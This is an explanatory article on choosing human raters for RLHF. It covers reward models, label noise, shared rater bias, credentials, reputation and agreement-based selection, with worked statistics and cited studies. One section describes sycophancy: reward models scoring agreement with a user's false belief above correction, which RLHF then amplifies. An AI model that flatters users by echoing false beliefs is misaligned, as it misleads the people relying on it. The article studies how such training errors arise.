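# How to choose which humans supply feedback for training AI systems

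## How human judgements enter training, and what makes a rater good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer shows people, called raters, pairs of responses from a language model, records which response each rater prefers, and uses these records, called labels, to change the model. Developers adopted the method because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful one.

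RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, distinguishes it from training on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems. Developers also collect many labels from other AI models, and the balance between human and AI labels in the newest systems is not public. Still, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that collecting it well can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

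### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Response A bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Response B starts with sympathy, then suggests doing one practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. Suppose a rater picks B.

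That label helps to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons, to turn two scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for B gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) across all the comparisons. If B already leads by 1, the label "B is better" gives a loss of 0.31 and moves the scores slightly further apart. The opposite label would give a loss of 1.31 and move them closer together by a larger amount.

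A single label has little effect, so developers collect many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. The reward model had taken the raters' place, so whatever it had learned from them, good or bad, affected how it scored text they had never seen.

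A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point during this stage. In the idealised case, the final probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If B scores 1 more than A and λ is 0.5, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that used to produce both equally often would then produce B about seven times as often as A. Because the reward model scores features of text rather than memorised answers, sympathetic openings would probably become more common for worried users in general, provided other labels also favour them.

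Lambert points out that the chosen response in these data is better only relative to the alternative the rater saw, and both may be wrong. Raters also often mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers commonly discard that information before training and keep only which response was preferred.

### Which errors cancel and which the model learns

Suppose a rater's judgement of how much better B is than A equals the true difference plus a random error, which differs from rater to rater and averages zero, and a systematic error, which is the same for every rater. Averaging the judgements of n independent raters divides the typical random error by the square root of n, so 25 raters cut it to a fifth, but the systematic error is unchanged.

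The contrast is starker when raters vote. If each rater has an independent 70% chance of picking the better response, a majority of eleven raters picks it 92% of the time. But if a shared misconception gives each rater a 70% chance of picking the worse response, pooling makes the mistake more likely, and the majority is wrong 92% of the time.

Many preference datasets hold only one label per pair, so the reward model pools judgements across similar pairs. Random errors cancel only partly. If raters flip one label in ten at random, a response that really wins 80% of comparisons will appear to win 74%, which preserves the order but narrows the gap. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured this effect by randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, and training reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy at predicting the preferred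 response fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model stayed above 61% until more than 30% were swapped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was much more sensitive, halving with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

When 50% of the labels were swapped, they held no information, and accuracy was at chance. Randomising half the labels does less damage, because a random label is right about half the time by luck. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised half of a reward model's training labels, which would make only about a quarter of all the labels wrong, and the model still scored 0.757 on a benchmark. When every label was random, the score dropped to 0.532. Errors that raters share do harm when they change which response wins, but a systematic shift in the ratings did little damage in the same experiments, presumably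 because it left most responses in the same order.

Real mistakes are not spread evenly, however. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at about 39% in HH-RLHF and under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled set, and notes that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu's experiments suggest that errors do the most harm there. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps reversed the smaller reward model's ranking on 40% of pairs, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps reversed only 23%. Wu also secretly showed 50 human raters the response they had rejected and asked them to justify having chosen it. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials, which suggests that some labels record preferences the raters barely held.

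Systematic error enters training by a different route, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a case where a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preferences some common cause has shifted by δ. The pooled preference then moves by f × δ. If 20% of labels carry a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split in preferences becomes 53 to 47, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives the favoured response a lead of 0.12. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.1, the final stage of training turns that small lead into a roughly 3.3-fold increase in the favoured response's odds.

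Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that the shared cause is the strain of distressing annotation work, and their numbers are illustrative, but the algebra holds for any shared cause. They also show that raters who resemble one another give a false sense of precision. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, supply about as much independent information as 48 people. Nobody has measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

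Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, is the best-studied error that models may learn this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took prompts in which a user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Choosing the top-scoring response from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model will score agreement higher on average if raters favour it, as measured by the average log odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' preferences, and the experiment did not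 measure those preferences directly.

Some systematic error has little to do with raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of responses and found that automated preference models, which include reward models, went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. In Wu's experiment, even a reward model trained on pure noise tended to give longer responses higher scores, which better raters would not have fixed.

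### What counts as a useful label

Whether a rater is good depends on what the label is supposed to match, and there are three cases.

When the developer can check which answer is correct, as with a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests, a useful label picks the correct response. Developers hardly need raters for these questions, since they can automatically pair a correct answer, marked as chosen, with a wrong one, marked as rejected. The questions are mainly useful for measuring how accurate a rater is.

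Raters sometimes have to judge outputs whose quality is knowable in theory but that nobody can check yet. For example, a large program may have a security flaw that stays hidden for years. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for AI safety research, frames its work on human error around such outputs. A label for one of them is useful if it will turn out to be right. The fund lists reasons raters may make the same errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and it assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do.

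Sometimes the question depends on values or taste and has no single answer. The choice between the two replies to the nervous presenter is one example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another, in which one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. In these cases, a useful label accurately records what the rater, or the group the rater represents, prefers after reading both responses carefully. A rater can still do the job badly by skimming or misreading the instructions, but disagreement with other raters doesn't prove that a rater made a mistake. It is up to the developer to decide whose preferences should count.

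One comparison can mix these cases. A rater who compares two answers to a medical question judges both their accuracy and their bedside manner in a single choice.

### Selecting raters, and what selection can gain

Every method of choosing raters has a pool of people, a signal about each of them, and a rule that uses the signal to decide how much influence each person has. The rule may be a cut-off, which admits some people and rejects the rest, or a weight, which lets some labels count for more. The methods differ mostly in the signal they use, and there are three main signals.

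A proxy trait is a characteristic of the rater, such as a degree, years of experience or a reasoning-test score, used in place of evidence from the task itself. Inter-rater agreement is how often a rater gives an item the same label as other raters do. Known-answer performance is how well a rater does on questions whose answers the organiser knows but the rater does not. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) observes that research on the wisdom of crowds has mostly studied how to elicit and combine estimates and has taken individual skill as given, whereas selection involves looking for skilled individuals.

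One way to compare signals is by their correlation with skill, written r, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0 if the signal has no linear relationship with skill and 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. The signal accounts for a share of the variation in skill equal to r squared, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

Where people answer with probabilities, the usual measure of skill is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures, and some forecasting studies use it.)

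The third tool is out-of-sample testing, which measures people on questions that played no part in selecting or weighting them. Without it, luck can be mistaken for skill. If 100 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will get nine or more right, but that person can expect to get only five of the next ten right.

How much can a signal of a given strength buy? Breeders of plants and animals answered this long ago, because choosing parents for the next generation is the same statistical problem. The gain depends on how much individuals vary, how accurate the signal is and what proportion the breeder keeps, as Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, from a Dutch agricultural knowledge service, explains. In the form that carries over to raters:

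gain in average skill = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of skill in the pool and r is the correlation between signal and skill. The selection intensity i is the average signal of the people kept, in standard deviations above the pool's average. If signal and skill are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and they are linearly related), i depends only on the proportion kept. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* gives 1.755 for the top 10%, so keeping that group raises average skill by about 1.755r standard deviations.

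For r = 0.3 the gain is 1.755 × 0.3, or about 0.53 standard deviations. The average chosen rater would be at about the 70th percentile of the original pool, but roughly three in ten of those chosen would still be worse than the pool's average. Keeping just the top 1% raises i to 2.665 and the gain to only 0.80, and it rejects nine-tenths of the people who would have qualified in the top 10%. A signal with a correlation of 0.46 would achieve the same gain while keeping the top 10%.

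The r that matters is the correlation with skill on the target questions, which are those the developer wants labelled and does not already have answers to. An organiser can usually measure only the correlation with performance on other questions whose answers are known, and the two correlations may be far apart. For questions of value, the developer cannot estimate r without first defining skill. The benefit of selecting good raters also depends on what kind of error separates them from bad ones. If the error is mostly random, a developer can get much the same benefit by collecting more labels from ordinary raters. If raters across the pool tend to make the same error, more labels will not help, and a signal is worth paying for only if it finds the people who do not make that error.

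## Selecting by credentials, experience and reputation

Proxy traits such as credentials, experience and reputation are the easiest signals for a developer to collect. The developer can get them from a CV or a short form before any labelling begins, without known answers or a second rater for comparison. They are also easy to justify to outsiders, since few people would object to having doctors judge medical answers.

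A trait is useful for selecting raters only if it correlates with skill on the target questions and varies among applicants. A medical degree is probably a good guide to who can spot a dangerous dose but a poor one to who can spot a confusing explanation, and it cannot help a developer choose among 50 doctors. Experience also has to come with feedback. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) point out in *Expert Status and Performance* that judgement improves with practice in fields such as weather forecasting, where people soon find out whether they were right. Raters who compare thousands of responses get plenty of practice, but they can learn little from it unless someone tells them which labels were wrong.

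### Reputation among colleagues

Burgman and colleagues tested whether professionals know which of their colleagues are accurate. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand on subjects such as public health, biosecurity and weed ecology. Each had 13 to 25 participants, for a total of 123, whose relevant experience ranged from none to 50 years. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer test questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions, looked at one another's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again.

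The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85, although in some workshops most people were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. A developer who collected self-ratings, peer ratings and years of experience would therefore get much the same information three times.

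Peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the accuracy of their best guesses ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, where a positive number means that people with higher ratings were more accurate. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find accurate people is to test them.

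The results are slightly more favourable to reputation than that. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the workshops could have detected only a strong relationship. The six correlations average about 0.18 in both rounds, with more weight on the larger groups. The true figure may be higher, because a test of five to ten questions measures each person's accuracy only roughly, and that noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the correlation is 0.18, hiring the best-regarded 10% would raise average skill by about 0.32 standard deviations. That is worth having if it costs nothing, but reputation would account for only 3% of the variation in skill.

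In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was also about as accurate as the best-regarded member's answer, or more accurate. This comparison slightly favors the group, because it uses the answers the best-regarded member gave before the discussion.

Self-rated expertise can mislead because knowledge can raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1965 experiment in which psychologists grew more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, but their accuracy did not keep pace.

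### Fame and overconfidence

The best-known evidence against credentials comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts for some 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. Questions offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and experts divided ten points among them. The average expert barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

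Tetlock wrote, in a passage that Marquette University Law School reproduces, that doctorates, profession, policy experience, access to classified information and years in the job "made virtually no difference" to experts' accuracy. Experts also did no better in their own specialism than outside it. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) sums up the finding on fame as "More famous = less accurate". Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than obscure colleagues.

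Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. If the experts had said 70%, their score would have improved to 0.21. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that predictors of doom gave a 70% probability to bleak scenarios that happened about 12% of the time, for a much worse score of 0.44.

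Tetlock thinks the media cause the link between fame and overconfidence. A producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects more of the same will probably book the first. A developer who recruits well-known names may therefore get people whom the media chose for their confidence. Overconfidence matters most when raters state probabilities, because a rater who only has to pick A or B can be much too sure and still pick the better response.

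Several features of the study made experts look bad. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had no prize to win and no public ranking to worry about. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb, which are the ones where they agree and are usually right. His objection is fair when experts are compared with chance, but it is a weaker defense of using credentials to rank experts, because questions on which all experts agree cannot show which of them is better.

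Tetlock did find one trait that separated the experts by accuracy. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their views, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Yet Collins notes that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' errors were larger but in different directions, so many of the errors cancelled out. A developer therefore gains less from choosing the better thinkers if it will pool their answers anyway.

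### Academics, students and online workers

Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections and wars, which may be hard for anyone. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) gave a more manageable task to people with very different credentials. They first ran an experiment in which nearly 10,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The 18 conditions differed in how they motivated the workers. Some workers earned a cent per 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross, and some only read a request to try as hard as they could.

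The forecasters saw the average score in three conditions and predicted it in the other 15. They were 208 academics (mainly economists, with some psychologists), 465 students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the experiment. All could win a cash payment that grew with their accuracy, and one group of online workers was guaranteed such a payment.

| Forecasters | Average error of one person (points) | Error of the group's average forecast (points) | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
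|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students in economics | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The average score across the 15 conditions was 1,941 points, so a typical academic was off by about 9% and a typical online worker by 14%. The rank correlations measure how well a forecaster ranked the conditions from least to most effective. On this measure, individual online workers did as well as academics, and the workers' average forecast did better.

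Many online workers guessed too low in every condition. Because they shared this error, averaging 762 forecasts did not remove it, but the error barely changed the order of the conditions. This matters for RLHF because a rater who marks everything too harshly would give inaccurate scores out of ten but could still make good comparisons.

Averaging forecasts also made up for a lack of credentials. The average of five academics' forecasts was off by 114 points and the average of five undergraduates' by 115, both much better than one academic alone. The average for five online workers was off by 173 points, about the same as a single academic.

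Senior academics did not forecast more accurately than junior ones. Full professors were off by 16 points more than assistant professors, and a researcher with ten times as many citations was off by about 10 points more, although neither difference was significant once DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together. Behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists or psychologists. Academics who had written a paper on the idea behind a condition did not forecast that condition any better, and the data are precise enough to rule out a benefit of more than 8 points. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their research did no better than those who had not. The academics expected the 15 most-cited people among them to be more accurate than the rest, but those 15 were, if anything, less accurate.

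A single easy question was far more informative. One of the 15 conditions paid workers 4 cents per 100 points. The forecasters already knew that workers scored 2,029 on average for 1 cent and 2,175 for 10 cents, so an attentive forecaster could infer that the answer lay between them (it was 2,132). For each 100 points closer an online worker's forecast was on this question, their average error on the other 14 was 31 points lower. The difference was 24 points for students and 10 for academics.

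DellaVigna and Pope combined this question with the time each person took and how many forecasts they expected to get nearly right, then selected the fifth of each group predicted to be most accurate. To test this method out-of-sample, they predicted each person's accuracy with a formula fitted to other people. On the remaining 14 conditions, selection cut the online workers' average individual error from 272 points to 184, close to the academics' 175. The selected workers' average forecast was off by 67 points, compared with 95 for the academics' average forecast. Without the easy question, selection reduced the error of the workers' average forecast only to 107 points. The top fifth of students beat the academics both individually and as a group.

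Selecting among the academics barely reduced their average error, from 175 to 173. This fits the formula for the gain from selection, i × r × σ. Individual errors varied more than twice as much among online workers as among academics (a higher σ), and online workers' performance on one question better predicted their performance on the others (a higher r). A developer therefore has more to gain from testing a large, mixed pool than a small group of people who are all fairly good. However, the easy question was a much weaker guide to who would put the conditions in the right order, which is the skill needed for comparison labels.

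General reasoning tests fall between a credential and a question of this kind, because they measure performance but on a different task. Tetlock and colleagues report that the results of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011 supported psychologists who expected scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of finding patterns in abstract shapes, to predict accuracy.

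### Tasks that defeat lay raters

Most people have some idea of what makes others work harder, so the lay forecasters had some relevant knowledge. The case for selecting by credentials is stronger where lay people know almost nothing about the subject, because pooling their judgments won't make them accurate. If eleven independent raters are each right 52% of the time, their majority vote is right only 55% of the time.

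Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34%, against 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. General ability and doctoral training were not enough unless the training was in the right subject.

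The gap between specialists and non-specialists is wider than a developer should expect on ordinary questions, because the question writers earned bonuses when specialists succeeded and non-specialists failed. Leading language models overtook the specialists on these questions in 2024, so a doctorate in the right field no longer guarantees that a rater can answer more accurately than the model.

Useful experience may not appear on a CV. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to read 300 articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. People who rarely used language models did little better than guessing. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was correct for 299 of the 300 articles, though the five had no special training. At least for this task, a developer could find such people just by asking how often they use language models for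 writing.

On questions of taste, expert and lay raters can disagree without either being wrong. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers with and without graduate training in creative writing to compare passages by trained writers with AI imitations of famous authors. When the AI worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI passages, and lay readers shifted the same way. The choice between expert and lay raters therefore affected the results much more before this training than after it, so a developer may need to compare the two groups again as its models improve.

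### A minimum requirement or a ranking

Most of the evidence against credentials comes from comparing people who already have them. In Tetlock's study, the experts easily beat the Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the same questions, but doctorates and years of experience did not predict which experts were more accurate. Dan Gardner and Tetlock suggest in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that more knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Beyond that level, they estimate that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes have close to zero predictive value.

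Part of the explanation is statistical. Once a developer has used a trait to admit people, those admitted differ less on it, so it has less power to tell them apart. If r is the correlation between trait and skill in the whole population, and the trait varies only u times as much among the people admitted, the correlation among them is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that the correlation between a trait and skill, r, is 0.5 and the developer admits only the top tenth on the trait. If trait and skill are jointly normal, the trait's standard deviation among those admitted is about 0.41 times its value among everyone (u), and the correlation falls to 0.23. The trait accounts for 25% of the variation in skill among everyone but only about 5% among those admitted, so using it again to choose among them adds little.

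This cannot be the full explanation, because the participants in Burgman's workshops ranged from novices to people with decades of experience, and status was still a weak guide to accuracy. Experience probably helps most until someone understands the questions, after which accuracy depends more on care, judgement and feedback, all of which are hard to assess from a CV.

A credential makes sense as a minimum requirement when people without it are close to guessing and the training behind it covers the target questions. If developers know the answers to some of these questions, they can check this cheaply by giving them to a few people with the credential and a few without. If the people without the credential score near chance, the requirement is worth its cost. If they do nearly as well as those with it, as the undergraduates did in DellaVigna and Pope's study, the money would be better spent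 on more raters or a short test.

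## Selecting by agreement with other raters

To measure agreement, a developer needs only items that several raters have labelled. It does not need to know the correct answers, so it can measure agreement on the target questions themselves, which is an advantage over a CV or a test made up of other questions. But raters may agree because they have all made the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

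The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. Each cell below shows the number of items that received that pair of labels.

| | Owen chose 0 | Owen chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg chose 0 | 5 items | 3 items |
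| Meg chose 1 | 1 item | 1 item |

They agree on six items out of ten, or 60%, but they could have done nearly as well by luck. Meg used the label 1 for 20% of the items and Owen used it for 40%. If both had scattered their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on a 1 for 8% of items (0.2 × 0.4) and on a 0 for 48% (0.8 × 0.6), or 56% in all. Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction for chance, measures how much of the possible improvement on luck the raters achieved:

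κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. To calculate it, a developer divides the raters' actual rate of disagreement by the rate that luck alone would produce, then subtracts the result from 1. Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of items. Together they used fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095.

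The two measures give nearly the same value here, but alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing labels, and with scales on which small mismatches should count less than large ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four raters sort 12 items into five numbered categories and leave some blank. Alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.85 if each counts in proportion to the square of its size. Alpha suits preference data because each rater usually sees only a fraction of the items.

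Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case where 95% of items belong to one category. Raters who labelled at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. If a developer shows pairs of responses in random order, expected agreement is close to 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of about 0.5.

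There is no general answer to whether a kappa of 0.5 is good enough. Researchers often label ranges of kappa "moderate" or "substantial", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that they do not all accept the same thresholds. A low kappa may also result from vague instructions or ambiguous items, which replacing the raters would not fix.

### Why a high score does not show accuracy

Artstein and Poesio distinguish reliability (consistency between raters) from validity (whether the labels are correct). Raters may agree because they share a prejudice, so agreement alone does not show that their labels are correct.

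Raters who are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as raters who are usually right. If two raters choose between two labels and each is independently right 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Two independent raters who are each right only 30% of the time also agree on 58%. Correcting for chance agreement does not help, because the correction is calculated from the same labels.

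Some ways of raising agreement make labels worse. James warns that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, and that oversimplified guidelines can do the same. For example, raters told to prefer the response with more citations would agree almost perfectly, whether or not the citations were real.

### When similar raters are accurate raters

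Even so, agreement can identify accurate raters under a condition that Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out for yes-or-no questions. Take a rater who is right with probability p_i and compare their answers with those of a benchmark rater, who is right with probability p. If their errors are independent, they give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected similarity is

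S = p_i p + (1 − p_i)(1 − p)

Subtracting this from the same expression for a second rater, j, gives

S_j − S_i = (p_j − p_i)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive only if the benchmark is right more than half the time. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Against a benchmark who is right 80% of the time, their expected similarities are 0.74 and 0.56, so the more accurate rater scores higher. Against a benchmark who is right 40% of the time, they are 0.42 and 0.48, and the order reverses. If the benchmark is guessing, every rater's expected similarity is 0.5.

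A developer rarely knows whether a particular benchmark is any good, so Kurvers and colleagues average each rater's agreement with all the others. The condition then applies to the pool, so the raters other than the two being compared must be right more than half the time on average.

The same factor also determines how much a difference in skill affects similarity. In a large pool that averages 80% accuracy, two raters whose accuracy differs by 20 percentage points will differ in similarity by about 12 points. If the pool averages 55%, the difference in similarity shrinks to 2 points, which chance can easily hide when each rater is compared with only a few others. So agreement is a weaker signal on hard questions, where a developer would most like to know which raters to trust.

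Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with known correct answers. They measured how often each person agreed with the others and how often that person was right. For the cancer cases, they used an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the disease.

| Task | Raters | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
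| Skin cancer, from images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasting | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are far stronger than the average of about 0.18 for reputation in Burgman's workshops. They slightly overstate how well the method works, because similarity and accuracy are measured on the same cases, so a lucky guess usually raises both.

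The researchers therefore also ran out-of-sample tests. They ranked people by similarity on up to 60 randomly chosen cases, kept the top 50%, 25% or 5%, and measured their accuracy on other cases. In all four datasets the selected people beat the average, and they did better still with more cases or a stricter cut-off. About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out good performers reliably. Groups of three similar people reached more accurate majority votes than groups of three chosen without regard to similarity.

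Selecting raters by agreement works because accurate raters give similar answers, while inaccurate raters tend to make different errors. It mostly removes raters with idiosyncratic errors, which pooling several raters' labels would largely cancel anyway. A developer that buys one label per pair therefore has more to gain from the method than a developer that pools ten.

Selecting raters by similarity does not remove errors that most of the pool shares. Kurvers and colleagues found that in cases the majority got wrong, raters who were more similar to others were no longer more accurate, and the method did not identify the people who could solve those cases.

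Asking raters how sure they are does not fix this. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had people judge which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, then put them in hypothetical pairs and took the more confident member's answer. On items that most people got right, this answer was correct 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better member of each pair. On items that most people got wrong, it was correct 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better member. People tended to be more confident when they gave the popular answer, even though nobody knew what the others had said. Similarly, someone who says the capital of Australia is Sydney may well be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra.

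### Scoring forecasts against the consensus

When raters give probabilities, counting matches discards information because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. Proxy scoring uses the probabilities themselves, and Atanasov and Himmelstein describe its usual form as similar to a Brier score, except that it measures a forecast's squared distance from the crowd's consensus forecast instead of from the actual outcome. If the consensus is 70%, a forecast of 90% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.09.

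The method's advantage is that an organiser can score forecasts immediately, before anyone knows the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) presents the method, which was designed for this purpose. On data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, it was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions.

It may seem odd that the crowd's opinion could stand in for the truth, but the algebra is simple. Suppose an event has a true probability π and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

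(q − π)² + π(1 − π)

Now replace the outcome with a consensus that equals π on average, has variance v, and does not depend on this forecaster's own error. The expected score becomes

(q − π)² + v

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, so both scores rank forecasters the same way on average. Scoring against the consensus can also be less noisy. For an event with a 50% chance, the outcome adds 0.25 to the expected score, while a consensus that is typically off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01. This probably explains why the method does well with few questions, when ordinary scores depend heavily on luck.

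All of this fails if the consensus is biased. If it is too high by b on average, the first term becomes (q − π − b)², and the forecaster with the same bias gets the best score. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the consensus is 60%. A well-informed forecaster who says 30% scores 0.09, and one who repeats the consensus gets a perfect 0. Forecasting tournaments have measured how closely proxy scores track accuracy in practice.

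### Using what raters expect others to say

Other methods try to reward honest or well-informed answers without simply rewarding the most common one. They rely on the fact that a person's own view is evidence about what others will think.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays a rater according to how well their label predicts another rater's label. Suppose half of all responses are safe and raters judge safety correctly 80% of the time. A rater who sees a response as safe should expect a second rater to call it safe with probability 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). A rater who sees it as unsafe should put that probability at 32%. The organiser converts the first rater's label into the corresponding forecast and scores it against the second rater's label. If the second rater is honest, the first earns the most on average by being honest too.

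To make that conversion, the organiser has to know how common safe responses are and how accurate raters are, and the raters have to share those beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

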